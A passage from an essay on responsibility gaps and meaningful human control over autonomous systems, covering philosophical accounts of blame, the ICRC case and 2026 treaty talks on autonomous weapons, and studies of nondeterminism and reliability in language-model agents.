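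Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, go further and argue that gaps can have some value. They imagine a government choosing between human officials and an equally accurate AI system to decide who receives financial aid. An official who wrongly refuses an applicant may suffer sanctions and guilt. Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, they add that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer even without such consequences. If your daughter had been in a fight and nobody, including her, could ever find out who started it, you would still hope, for her sake, that it wasn't her. An AI system that creates a gap spares officials this harm, which gives the government one reason to use it. Munch and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that gaps exist, and they accept that other reasons may outweigh this one.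 Danaher's case in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* is narrower, since it depends on choices in which every option is morally bad.

The benefit to officials is probably smaller than it looks. An official who makes an honest mistake after taking proper care has arguably done nothing blameworthy, so the AI system spares her little blame. It mainly helps officials who would have been careless or malicious. The applicant loses a person who would have had to answer to him. If the argument from risk is right, the government that chose the system is still responsible for its errors.

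### Taking responsibility without fault

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In a passage that Popa quotes, he says that optimists and pessimists both assume technology poses an "especially unique problem" for moral and legal practice. Tigard rejects this assumption because he sees responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. Responsibility is somewhat flexible, since parents apologise for a window their child broke and ministers resign over mistakes they knew nothing about. But people can also extend responsibility unfairly, so Tigard's view needs some way to tell fair extensions from unfair ones.

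This view could be extended by having somebody accept responsibility in advance. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke discuss a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a person in high office, such as a general, sign a "blank check" for whatever an autonomous machine does. They call this scapegoating and add that it can't work for the owner of a self-driving car, who holds no high office. The charge of scapegoating is a little harsh if the general really volunteered. Still, agreeing to take the blame does not make anyone blameworthy, though it can give the general a duty to explain what happened, and perhaps to pay.

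Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke prefer to make the user responsible from the start. Society lets people act freely only if they respect the same freedom in others and accept blame when they fail to. A machine can do neither, so it has no right of its own to act and relies on a right its user lends it. They expect this rule to make users careful and to push companies indirectly towards safer products. But the rule puts the burden on the person who often knows least about the risk. The receptionist in the clinic sees one robot that will probably never hurt anyone, while its manufacturer can expect several hundred injuries a year.

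Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that type, even if they are not to blame. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but he would behave appallingly if he said that the accident had nothing to do with him. He could answer for it briefly, by explaining that he did his best but failed for reasons beyond his control, and by apologising.

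If the lorry drives itself, several people may have to answer for a crash. Kiener imagines an engineer whose software speeds up when fog briefly clears, and an owner who has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with poor grip. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Both people must answer for it, and neither can point to the other as an excuse. With the testers, regulators and interface designers included, there are too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is how to deal with them all in practice.

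Kiener gives a convincing account of what a decent person does after an accident. The account closes what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap in moral accountability, but not their culpability gap, because Kiener does not claim that any of the people who build and release the machine deserve blame.

### When everyone took due care

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) concentrates on harms that nobody foresaw and nobody was negligent in failing to foresee. In one of her invented cases, a good care home uses robots that help residents stand up, adjusting their pressure and speed to each person. Gerontologists and physical therapists helped to develop the robot and make sure it was safe. A resident called Tom expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull much too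 hard, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

Porter analyses such cases as delegation because an autonomous system, unlike an ordinary tool, takes over decisions within a task. People who delegate start the task, authorise a substitute and let it act in their place, so Porter attributes the results to them as if they had acted themselves. She counts the people who put the system to work, the regulators who approve it and the engineers who set its limits as delegators. Their loss of control doesn't excuse them, because delegating means handing over control.

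Porter separates this *attributability* from *blameworthiness*. If a harm is attributable to people, others may ask them to justify their part in it. Whether they are also to blame depends on their answer. To avoid blame, they need to have met a reasonable standard of care, asked moral questions about the risk, such as whether the people exposed to it also benefit, and had a purpose good enough to justify it. The lifting robots help residents, Tom included, and spare the staff heavy work, so the home and the engineers may well meet these conditions. They would still owe Tom an explanation, because people can be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it.

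Porter's requirement of a good purpose is stricter than the ordinary rule against negligence. In another case, Jacinta's self-driving car injures a child on the way to the supermarket, and Porter asks whether convenience was a good enough reason to put pedestrians at risk. Many careful people who drive themselves to the shops would fail that standard too. Jacinta could deserve blame even if the automated car was the safer way to do her shopping. Porter thinks delegation imposes a special kind of risk, because a machine may cause harm in surprising ways that a human driver would not. But a pedestrian might reasonably care more about the chance of being hit than about how surprising the accident would be.

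### Blame for a risk and blame for a death

Defenders of the gap can accept most of this and reply that answering for a risk is different from being to blame for a particular harm. Suppose two small firms release equally well-tested robots with the failure rate used above, one in 100,000. Each firm's robots make 100,000 trips, so each firm has about a 37% chance of no serious accident. One firm has none, and one of the other firm's robots kills a child. The firms made the same decision on the same evidence. If they deserve blame for it, they seem to deserve the same amount, and then nobody deserves extra blame for the child's death.

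Porter answers, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, that the unlucky firm is no more blameworthy than the lucky one but is blameworthy for more things, including the death. This works only if the firm did something blameworthy. The driver with epilepsy did, since he should not have been on the road. But if the robots replaced vans that hurt twice as many people, releasing them may have been the right decision, and then the firm did nothing wrong that could make it blameworthy for the death. So the argument from risk supports blame most clearly when the maker was careless, and Königs showed that those cases were never responsibility gaps.

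People who deny that there is a responsibility gap can say that any remaining harm is ordinary bad luck, like the failure of a well-maintained brake, which nobody calls a responsibility gap. Defenders of the gap find the comparison misleading, because a brake does not select its victim. If an autonomous car mounts the pavement to avoid a dent and kills somebody, people would certainly blame a human driver for doing the same. Defenders compare the machine's behaviour to a human act, while opponents compare it to an equipment failure, and measuring the machine's error rate cannot settle which comparison is right.

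*Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that a key open question is how much weight to give the "reactive attitudes", which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards people who treat us badly or well. If a dead child's parents are owed a person whom they can rightly resent, there may be a responsibility gap when the firm was careful. But if they are owed an explanation, compensation and a safer robot, the firm can provide these even if it is not to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into two, one about knowledge and one about control.

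The two sides also disagree about machines whose failure rate nobody knows. Porter distinguishes decisions under risk, where people can assign fairly strict probabilities to the outcomes, from decisions under uncertainty, where they can't list every outcome beforehand. She observes that decision-makers often treat uncertainty as risk because they need a threshold to act on. If a robot keeps learning after release, last year's failure figures may be useless. The Cambridge chapter concedes that there may be a responsibility gap if the consequences really were unforeseeable. A stricter opponent of the gap could say that releasing a machine without any usable estimate of its failures is careless, so its maker is still to blame. Matthias would reply that society can't do without such machines.

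## The view that humans must keep control or not use the machine

Some writers argue that if nobody can foresee or stop what a machine will do, its makers should redesign it until somebody can, and that otherwise people should not use it. They want this decided before the machine is used, whereas both sides in the dispute over blame begin with a harm that has already happened. Sparrow rejected autonomous weapons through an argument about blame, but most arguments for control do not need his premise about just war.

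What these writers want is usually called *meaningful human control*. The term comes from diplomacy over autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so be morally responsible for them. Veluwenkamp notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that people in many other fields now use it for the kind of control that would prevent responsibility gaps. Many officials and scholars endorsed the principle before anyone had worked out what engineers would have to build to satisfy it.

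### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify what human control requires. They point out that having a person present is not enough, since somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but hardly controls it.

This view starts from a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in trouble outside but cannot make himself go out to help fails the first condition, because the process behind his behavior does not respond to reasons he accepts. A brainwashed person fails the second, because he may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Someone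 who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because she knew she was relying on chance.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, which gives them two conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
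- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The test for tracking, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would have done if the facts had been different. If a commander relies on a system to detect children near a target, it has to detect them when they are there and report none when there are none, and the attack has to change accordingly. A good record does not prove that a system meets this test. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs correctly, but it relied on the background and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

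The relevant reasons need not be the user's. An automated car should obey traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry, so the reasons it tracks are partly those of legislators.

Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as when a driver takes the wheel despite his doctor's warning about seizures. Likewise, a pilot should check before take-off that the cockpit systems will let him act as he should in an emergency, and the designers should make that check possible. If they have made it impossible, responsibility for a collision may trace back to them.

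Neither condition requires a deterministic machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow probabilistic systems, as long as they respond reliably enough for the purpose. A random step therefore does not by itself put a machine beyond human control. But the theory sets no threshold for reliability, so somebody still has to choose one.

### A car and a parcel robot

In 2016, a driver died when his car, which was driving itself, failed to distinguish a large white lorry from the sky. This was a failure of tracking, because everybody involved had a reason for the car to brake for a lorry, and the car did not respond to the lorry's presence. Better cameras might fix this, but so might changing the roads on which the car drives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car which cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control in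 a lane that keeps them out.

A car that relies on its driver as a backup can also fail the tracing condition. Suppose the engineers know that it sometimes misses pale lorries, but consider it the driver's job to watch for them. The driver accepts responsibility, but believes the car detects everything. Then nobody both understands the car and feels answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it, and they think it produces a responsibility gap. They recommend training and licensing, along with research into whether drivers can do what designers expect of them.

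The parcel robot that holds a fire door open fails at tracking. It responds to the receptionist's reason for sending it, since it would go elsewhere if she gave it another address. But it doesn't respond to the building safety officer's reason for keeping fire doors shut. Tracing may still be intact, since an engineer at the manufacturer may know that the robot adopts steps nobody listed and accept that she will have to answer for them.

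The demand for control goes beyond the argument from risk. A manufacturer that knows its robots will do harmful things, and is ready to answer for them, has met the tracing condition, but its robots are still out of control.

The robot does not fail just because it chose its own sub-goal. It could invent a new route every day that nobody could forecast and still pass, if it dropped any step that blocked an exit. So meaningful human control is compatible with a good deal of unpredictability about how a machine does its task, provided that its choices would change with the reasons that matter. This is hard to test when a machine can choose among very many steps, because nobody can list beforehand every reason that a step might go against. Learning after release also makes tracing harder, since the engineer may understand only the version she shipped.

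It is also unclear whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't comply with the laws of war. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it tracks her reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and they accept that control therefore doesn't guarantee good conduct. But if her reasons are the relevant ones, it is hard to see why a manufacturer that cares only about fast deliveries couldn't say the same of its own reasons and its robot. The robot fails to track the relevant reasons only if somebody has already decided that the safety officer's reasons count, and that is an ethical or legal decision, not an engineering one.

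### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss the loss of control at length seldom define control. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. It concerns whether people get what they want, which may require something other than control over an AI system, the focus of most earlier definitions. They give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest.

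Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working *control loop* for repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need *requisite variety*, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of the parts must fit well enough with the goals of the whole and one another.

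These requirements help explain what went wrong in the clinic. The clinic aims to deliver medicine and keep patients safe, but the robot's sub-goal served delivery at the expense of safety, so it conflicted with the clinic's overall goals. If no sensor reported that the door was open, the control loop had failed too. The control loop also fails for Wiener's factory owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production.

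Under this definition, a clinic's staff may be unable to steer its robot and still control what they care about, for example if the fire doors close automatically when the alarm sounds. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. A few dozen robots that keep jamming the lifts could stop a hospital from treating patients on time, though the robots would control nothing. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI can cause people to lose some control even if it is far from superintelligent (much more capable than any human), and that this has been possible for a long time.

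They add that control is always relative to somebody, which matters more for responsibility than their definition can show. By their standard, a company that expects its robots to cause 400 serious injuries a year is in control if it meets its sales and safety targets, but the people its robots run into are not. Reliably achieving one's goals is also no evidence that one will answer for the side effects, so the definition can supplement the tracing condition but can't replace it.

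### The Red Cross case for a ban

Some machines may be better left unused. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), which works to protect people in armed conflict, asked states to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. These weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

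The ICRC wants states to prohibit *unpredictable* autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This standard depends on what people know about a weapon's effects, whether or not the weapon contains a random step. A landmine, which some experts call a crude autonomous weapon, is about as deterministic as a weapon can be, but the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it.

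The ICRC thinks every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable for this reason. Busy surroundings, longer missions and wider areas make these weapons less predictable. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the design itself, because people struggle to understand how the weapon works in any setting. If the weapon also changes its targeting as it learns in use, lawyers can't reasonably determine whether it is lawful.

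The legal argument for this view is that the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons, meaning weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. If users cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike, they cannot limit its effects. They also cannot explain afterwards why it hit a particular person, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

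How strict the ban would be depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. A warship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, but it would presumably meet the standard if it operated for a few minutes, far from shipping lanes, with an operator able to stop it. The same software might not meet the standard in a city. The ICRC would permit weapons that do, but would limit their targets, the duration, area and scale of their operation, and their use near civilians. It would also require effective supervision.

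The ICRC would separately prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, even if the weapons are predictable. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at once, and people surrender in too many ways for a target profile to describe. The commander's judgement may also be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. The proposal also rests on an ethical objection to letting a machine process determine who lives or dies.

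Armed forces have reasons to want these weapons, which react faster than weapons that wait for an operator, keep working when an enemy jams communications, and allow a few people to deploy many machines. Some supporters also say the weapons would comply with the laws of war better than humans do. The ICRC rejects this comparison because humans are using the weapon in either case. The difference is whether those people pick the specific targets, and the ICRC says that not doing so can only make existing difficulties worse.

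The corrected comparison is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Only evidence can show whether soldiers who pick their own targets harm fewer civilians than soldiers who rely on a machine, and frightened soldiers sometimes pick terrible targets. The ICRC (2019) made a more modest argument that is harder to dismiss. Industry standards for self-driving cars, autopilots and industrial robots already set strict requirements for predictability, human supervision and a means of switching off or failing safely, so it would be odd to require less of a machine designed to kill.

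Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are less absolute. In 2018 they judged that a weapon that starts attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment is outside meaningful human control. But they reject the view that a person must always approve each attack shortly beforehand, because people can exercise control long before an attack. A future weapon might be under meaningful human control if commanders really understood it. The two doubt that current procedures ensure this understanding, since a general would have to assess, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the law where it would be used, whether an enemy could take it over, and whether anyone could switch it off at once.

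### The weapons talks after November 2026

The main forum for a ban is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Support for binding rules was broad before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, not led by any great military power, had proposed negotiations on a treaty text. A Peruvian ambassador drew up a timetable to complete a draft by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but its count includes states that were only open to negotiating, according to JURIST's *UN arms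 conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier Russian paper which held that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. According to JURIST, most governments replied that the existing laws were not designed for automated targeting.

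Russia and the ICRC both believe that existing law prohibits some unpredictable weapons. The ICRC wants a treaty partly to make clear which ones. Without that clarity, each state decides for itself whether it understands its own weapons well enough, and a state that has paid for a weapon will not judge this strictly. Russia's objection has less force against a ban on targeting people, because such a ban would do more than restate existing law.

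The conference ended early on the morning of Saturday, 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last hours from the perspective of a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about two o'clock, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

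Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council in a statement whose title states that no weapon "should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

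So the convention contains no specific ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and any member can still veto one in 2028. Armed forces may use such weapons before a ban is agreed. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people apart from landmines. Activists now say that armed forces have used drones able to strike independently in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

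### Agents that write their own code

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face made a case for refusal outside war in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank AI systems by how much control the user gives up. The lowest level is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next. Models at higher levels choose which tool to use or whether to take another step. The highest level is a fully autonomous agent, which writes and runs new code without limits set by humans.

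They argue that the risks to people grow with each step up this scale. An agent that can act in more ways can also do more kinds of damage, and an early mistake can affect everything it does afterwards. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and support more limited agents that leave people in control. In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was false.

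The proposal is narrower than its title may suggest. Agents that write and run code are already common, so the limits that people put on them are what separate them from the forbidden kind. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, thinks that full autonomy in the philosophical sense would require a machine to form its own plan of life and revise it in the light of experience. Mitchell and colleagues would refuse machines that fall far short of that, since a machine can be "fully autonomous" in their sense without having purposes of its own.

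Their scale is less convincing as a measure of danger. Wheeler follows the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distinguishes how far experience has shaped a system, how far its behaviour arises from its own workings instead of an imposed design, and how far it can examine and change itself. A system can rank high on one of these and low on another. Risk also depends on what the system has access to. An agent that can write any code on an isolated computer may be safer than one that can only choose between two buttons, if one of them empties a bank account.

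### What refusal costs

People who refuse to use a machine are also responsible for what happens without it. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and automated cars would kill 600. If the government keeps the cars off the road for five years because nobody fully understands them, 2,000 more people will die. The same problem arises with Matthias's cancer-detection system, because a rule that a pathologist must be in control does nothing for patients in a place without one.

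This objection depends on somebody knowing that the machine is safer, which takes a lot of evidence to establish. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. If automated cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance that they would drive 300 million miles without a death is e^(−3), or about 5%. A maker would therefore need roughly 300 million miles without a death to be fairly confident that its cars were no worse. The case for accepting an opaque machine is weak while the machine is new or still changing, and becomes good once it has a long, stable overall record.

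A long and stable record may be enough to justify using a self-driving car, even if no one can explain each of its decisions. Autonomous weapons seldom acquire such a record, because wars differ and an enemy has reason to create conditions that the tests left out. It is therefore easier to defend requiring users to understand what will trigger each strike by a weapon than to defend a similar requirement for cars.

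One argument for the ban on weapons that target people is that a machine should not decide who dies. This objection would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers, but anyone who still held it would have to accept the deaths of some civilians whom the weapon would have spared.

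## Whether systems that set their own sub-goals are non-deterministic

A machine that sets its own sub-goals can be deterministic, because choosing a sub-goal is a calculation that doesn't require a random step. Non-determinism is still a common explanation for why such machines surprise people, which is where all three positions start. Real systems do behave differently when people give them the same task twice, because of training, the random choice of outputs, arithmetic on shared servers, changes in the surroundings, and learning after release. Engineers can completely remove some of these sources of variation, but doing so usually has drawbacks.

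### Chance in training

Engineers usually give a new neural network random starting weights and show it the training examples in a random order, so the same design and data can produce different networks. Reusing the same random numbers makes training repeatable only if everything else stays exactly the same. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partly trained a network, copied it, slightly altered one copy, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions, but the same change made later had little effect.

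Wider, shallower networks and networks that began training with smaller steps were less sensitive, but some sensitivity always remained near the start of training. Networks that already had general training were far more stable when engineers adapted them to a new task, but additional general training made some language models less stable.

If a manufacturer installs the same frozen weights in 5,000 robots, the random training process has happened only once, and the company can test the result. The weights' random origin does not make a robot behave differently from one day to the next.

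### The random choice of outputs

A language model gives a score to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The model picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At 0, the program takes the token with the highest score.

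So anyone who controls the temperature can remove this random step, or keep it and reuse the same seed. Setting the temperature to 0 sometimes makes an agent perform worse. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at 500 real software problems. With the simpler of two control programs, an agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and 0.

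Setting the temperature to 0 also did not make the runs identical. Over ten repeats of the whole test, DeepSWE-preview's score still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. The model does not sample tokens at random at temperature 0, so something else caused the variation.

### Arithmetic on a shared server

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released in September 2025, begins its explanation of nondeterminism with rounding. Computers usually store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. In exact arithmetic, 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20 is 0.1 in any order. A computer that first adds 0.1 to 10^20 rounds the 0.1 away and ends with 0, while one that first cancels the two large numbers ends with 0.1. When the company's researchers added eight numbers in thousands of random orders, they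 got 102 different totals.

The order can vary because a chip's many processors finish at unpredictable times. Many engineers had assumed this was the cause in language models, but the researchers found that it usually is not. They multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same answer every time.

The *batch size*, the number of requests that a server processes together, varies with how many other people are using the server at that moment. The software divides up its sums in whatever way keeps the processors busy for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, two processors may add two numbers each and then combine the results, as (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, one processor may add all four numbers in turn. The two totals can differ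 in their last digits.

A change in the last digits of the token scores usually doesn't affect the text. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from a different text, and the answers diverge.

To measure the effect, the Thinking Machines researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

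The researchers then replaced the server's routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the ordinary server.

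Later measurements by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the slowdown can be larger, with routines of this kind cutting a server's output by up to 74%. Their own system keeps the fast routines but pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model is writing its answers. It produced 15% to 324% more output than the slower routines. It also gives each request its own seed, so even random draws repeat on a second run. The system no longer guarantees identical results if the operator changes the hardware or the software version, and when few people are using the server, most of the computation goes to dummy entries.

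*LLM-42* (2026) describes another drawback. On a server with the slower routines, a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output of its whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly reserve repeatable answers for debugging and verification.

It's debatable whether any of this makes a language model non-deterministic. The server is deterministic if you count everyone's requests as its input, because the same requests in the same batches give the same outputs. But a single user can't see or control what others send, so the model is unpredictable to her even though nothing in it is random. To replay an accident, an investigator would need either a record of how the server batched other people's requests or a server that had the fix switched on from the start.

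### Changes in the surroundings and in the machine

A robot's inputs also include the light in the corridor and the people walking through it, and an office agent's inputs include whatever is on the screen. Researchers can keep these constant in a laboratory. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, did so by giving agents simulated calendars, inboxes and other tools that always returned the same answer to the same query. A clinic cannot do this while its corridors are in use, so the robot's manufacturer can only try to make it less sensitive to changes that don't matter.

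Learning after release, which can change even a deterministic machine's behaviour, is easier to remove. A manufacturer can freeze the weights, but this also removes the adaptation that made Matthias's lift useful. A compromise is to let the machine keep learning and save a copy of its weights each night, which at least lets an engineer find out later which version of the robot held the fire door open.

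### Why removing chance did not make agents reliable

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* why an agent that can do a task once cannot do it every time. In their tests on OSWorld, a collection of desktop computer tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten.

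The agent never solved about 22% of the tasks and succeeded only sometimes on another 42%. Its chance of success varied widely from task to task. In the study's other tests, its average success rate was about 58%. With that same chance on every task, it would have succeeded ten times in a row on only about one task in 250.

The study separates three possible causes: randomness while the agent is working, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plans the agent adopts. For each cause, the researchers changed one thing and ran every task three times. To remove randomness, they set the temperature to 0 and used routines that do not depend on batch size. To remove ambiguity, they rewrote the instructions to state what would count as success. The table gives the results before and after each change.

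| Agent | Change | Average success | Success on all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Randomness removed | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | Randomness removed | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Randomness removed | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | Clearer instructions | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Clearer instructions | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
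| Kimi 2.5 | Clearer instructions | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |

Removing randomness helped two agents and hurt the third, but all three still varied between runs. If nothing had varied, each task would have ended the same way all three times, and the last two columns would match after the change. For Qwen, they are 29.3% and 16.6%. The remaining variation probably came from the computer the agent was using, where a window may open slightly later in one run than in another and give the agent a different screenshot.

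Another of the study's tests supports this reading. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop that didn't affect the task, the share of tasks that Claude solved on all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, and GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%. Kimi's share hardly changed, but it was already low.

There is also a simpler reason why determinism does not guarantee reliability. A deterministic agent that has chosen a bad approach will choose it again, while some randomness gives an agent a chance of getting past an obstacle. The researchers also had each agent write one plan and reuse it on every run. Reusing the plan undid most of the harm to Qwen, but gave little or no consistent gain over the ordinary random agents.

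Clearer instructions helped all three agents that received them. A vague request leaves the agent to guess what the user wants, and it may guess differently each time. If the receptionist tells the parcel robot to take a box "upstairs", the robot may reasonably deliver it to the second floor on one trip and the third on the next. Feedback helped even more. When a simulated user explained what had gone wrong and let the agent try again, up to five times, Kimi's rate of success on all three runs rose from 35.7% to 63.4%. Retries without an explanation raised it to only 49.6%.

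These gains probably overstate what a careful user could achieve, because the researchers consulted the marking script when they wrote the clearer instructions, and real users seldom have one. The comparison between causes is also uneven, since the study removed randomness from smaller, weaker agents and clarified instructions for stronger ones. The study still shows that ambiguity is a separate problem, which no change to the arithmetic will fix.

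Evidence on the third cause is mixed. The researchers wrote plans based on what had worked in earlier runs and gave them to agents that already had the clearer instructions. After two rounds, GPT-5 solved 65.1% of tasks on all three runs, up from 57.6%. Kimi gained about four points, while Claude's score fell at first and then recovered most of the loss.

### The Princeton consistency measure

A success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks from one that has a 60% chance of solving each task. A hospital could give the first agent only the tasks it can solve, but could not do this with the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that distinguishes them. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)².

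The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/4. Dividing by that maximum gives 4p(1 − p), and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². Some values are:

- **p = 0.5:** (1.0 − 1)² = 0, the least consistent result possible.
- **p = 0.7:** (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16.
- **p = 0.9:** (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64 out of 1 on this scale. An agent that succeeds one time in ten gets the same score, because it fails as consistently as the first succeeds. In the example above, the agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while the agent with a 60% chance on each task scores 0.04.

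An earlier version of the formula was much harsher by mistake. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, it gave a score of 0 to any task on which the runs did not all succeed or all fail. Four successes in five now score 0.36. The new version is slightly too lenient with only five runs. A task that the system has an even chance of completing will score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can never split evenly and sometimes all have the same result. The researchers chose to describe the runs they saw rather than estimate the true odds, which is reasonable as long as readers know it.

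The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. It did every task five times, with the temperature set to 0 wherever the provider allowed it. Over those two years accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability, which includes consistency and things like coping with a reworded request, improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to do a task.

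The tracker's scores for consistency of outcome, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent that got its usual result on each task about 87% of the time would score 0.55. Consistency alone is no reason to trust an agent, since the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and still scored 0.80, mostly because it failed the same tasks each time.

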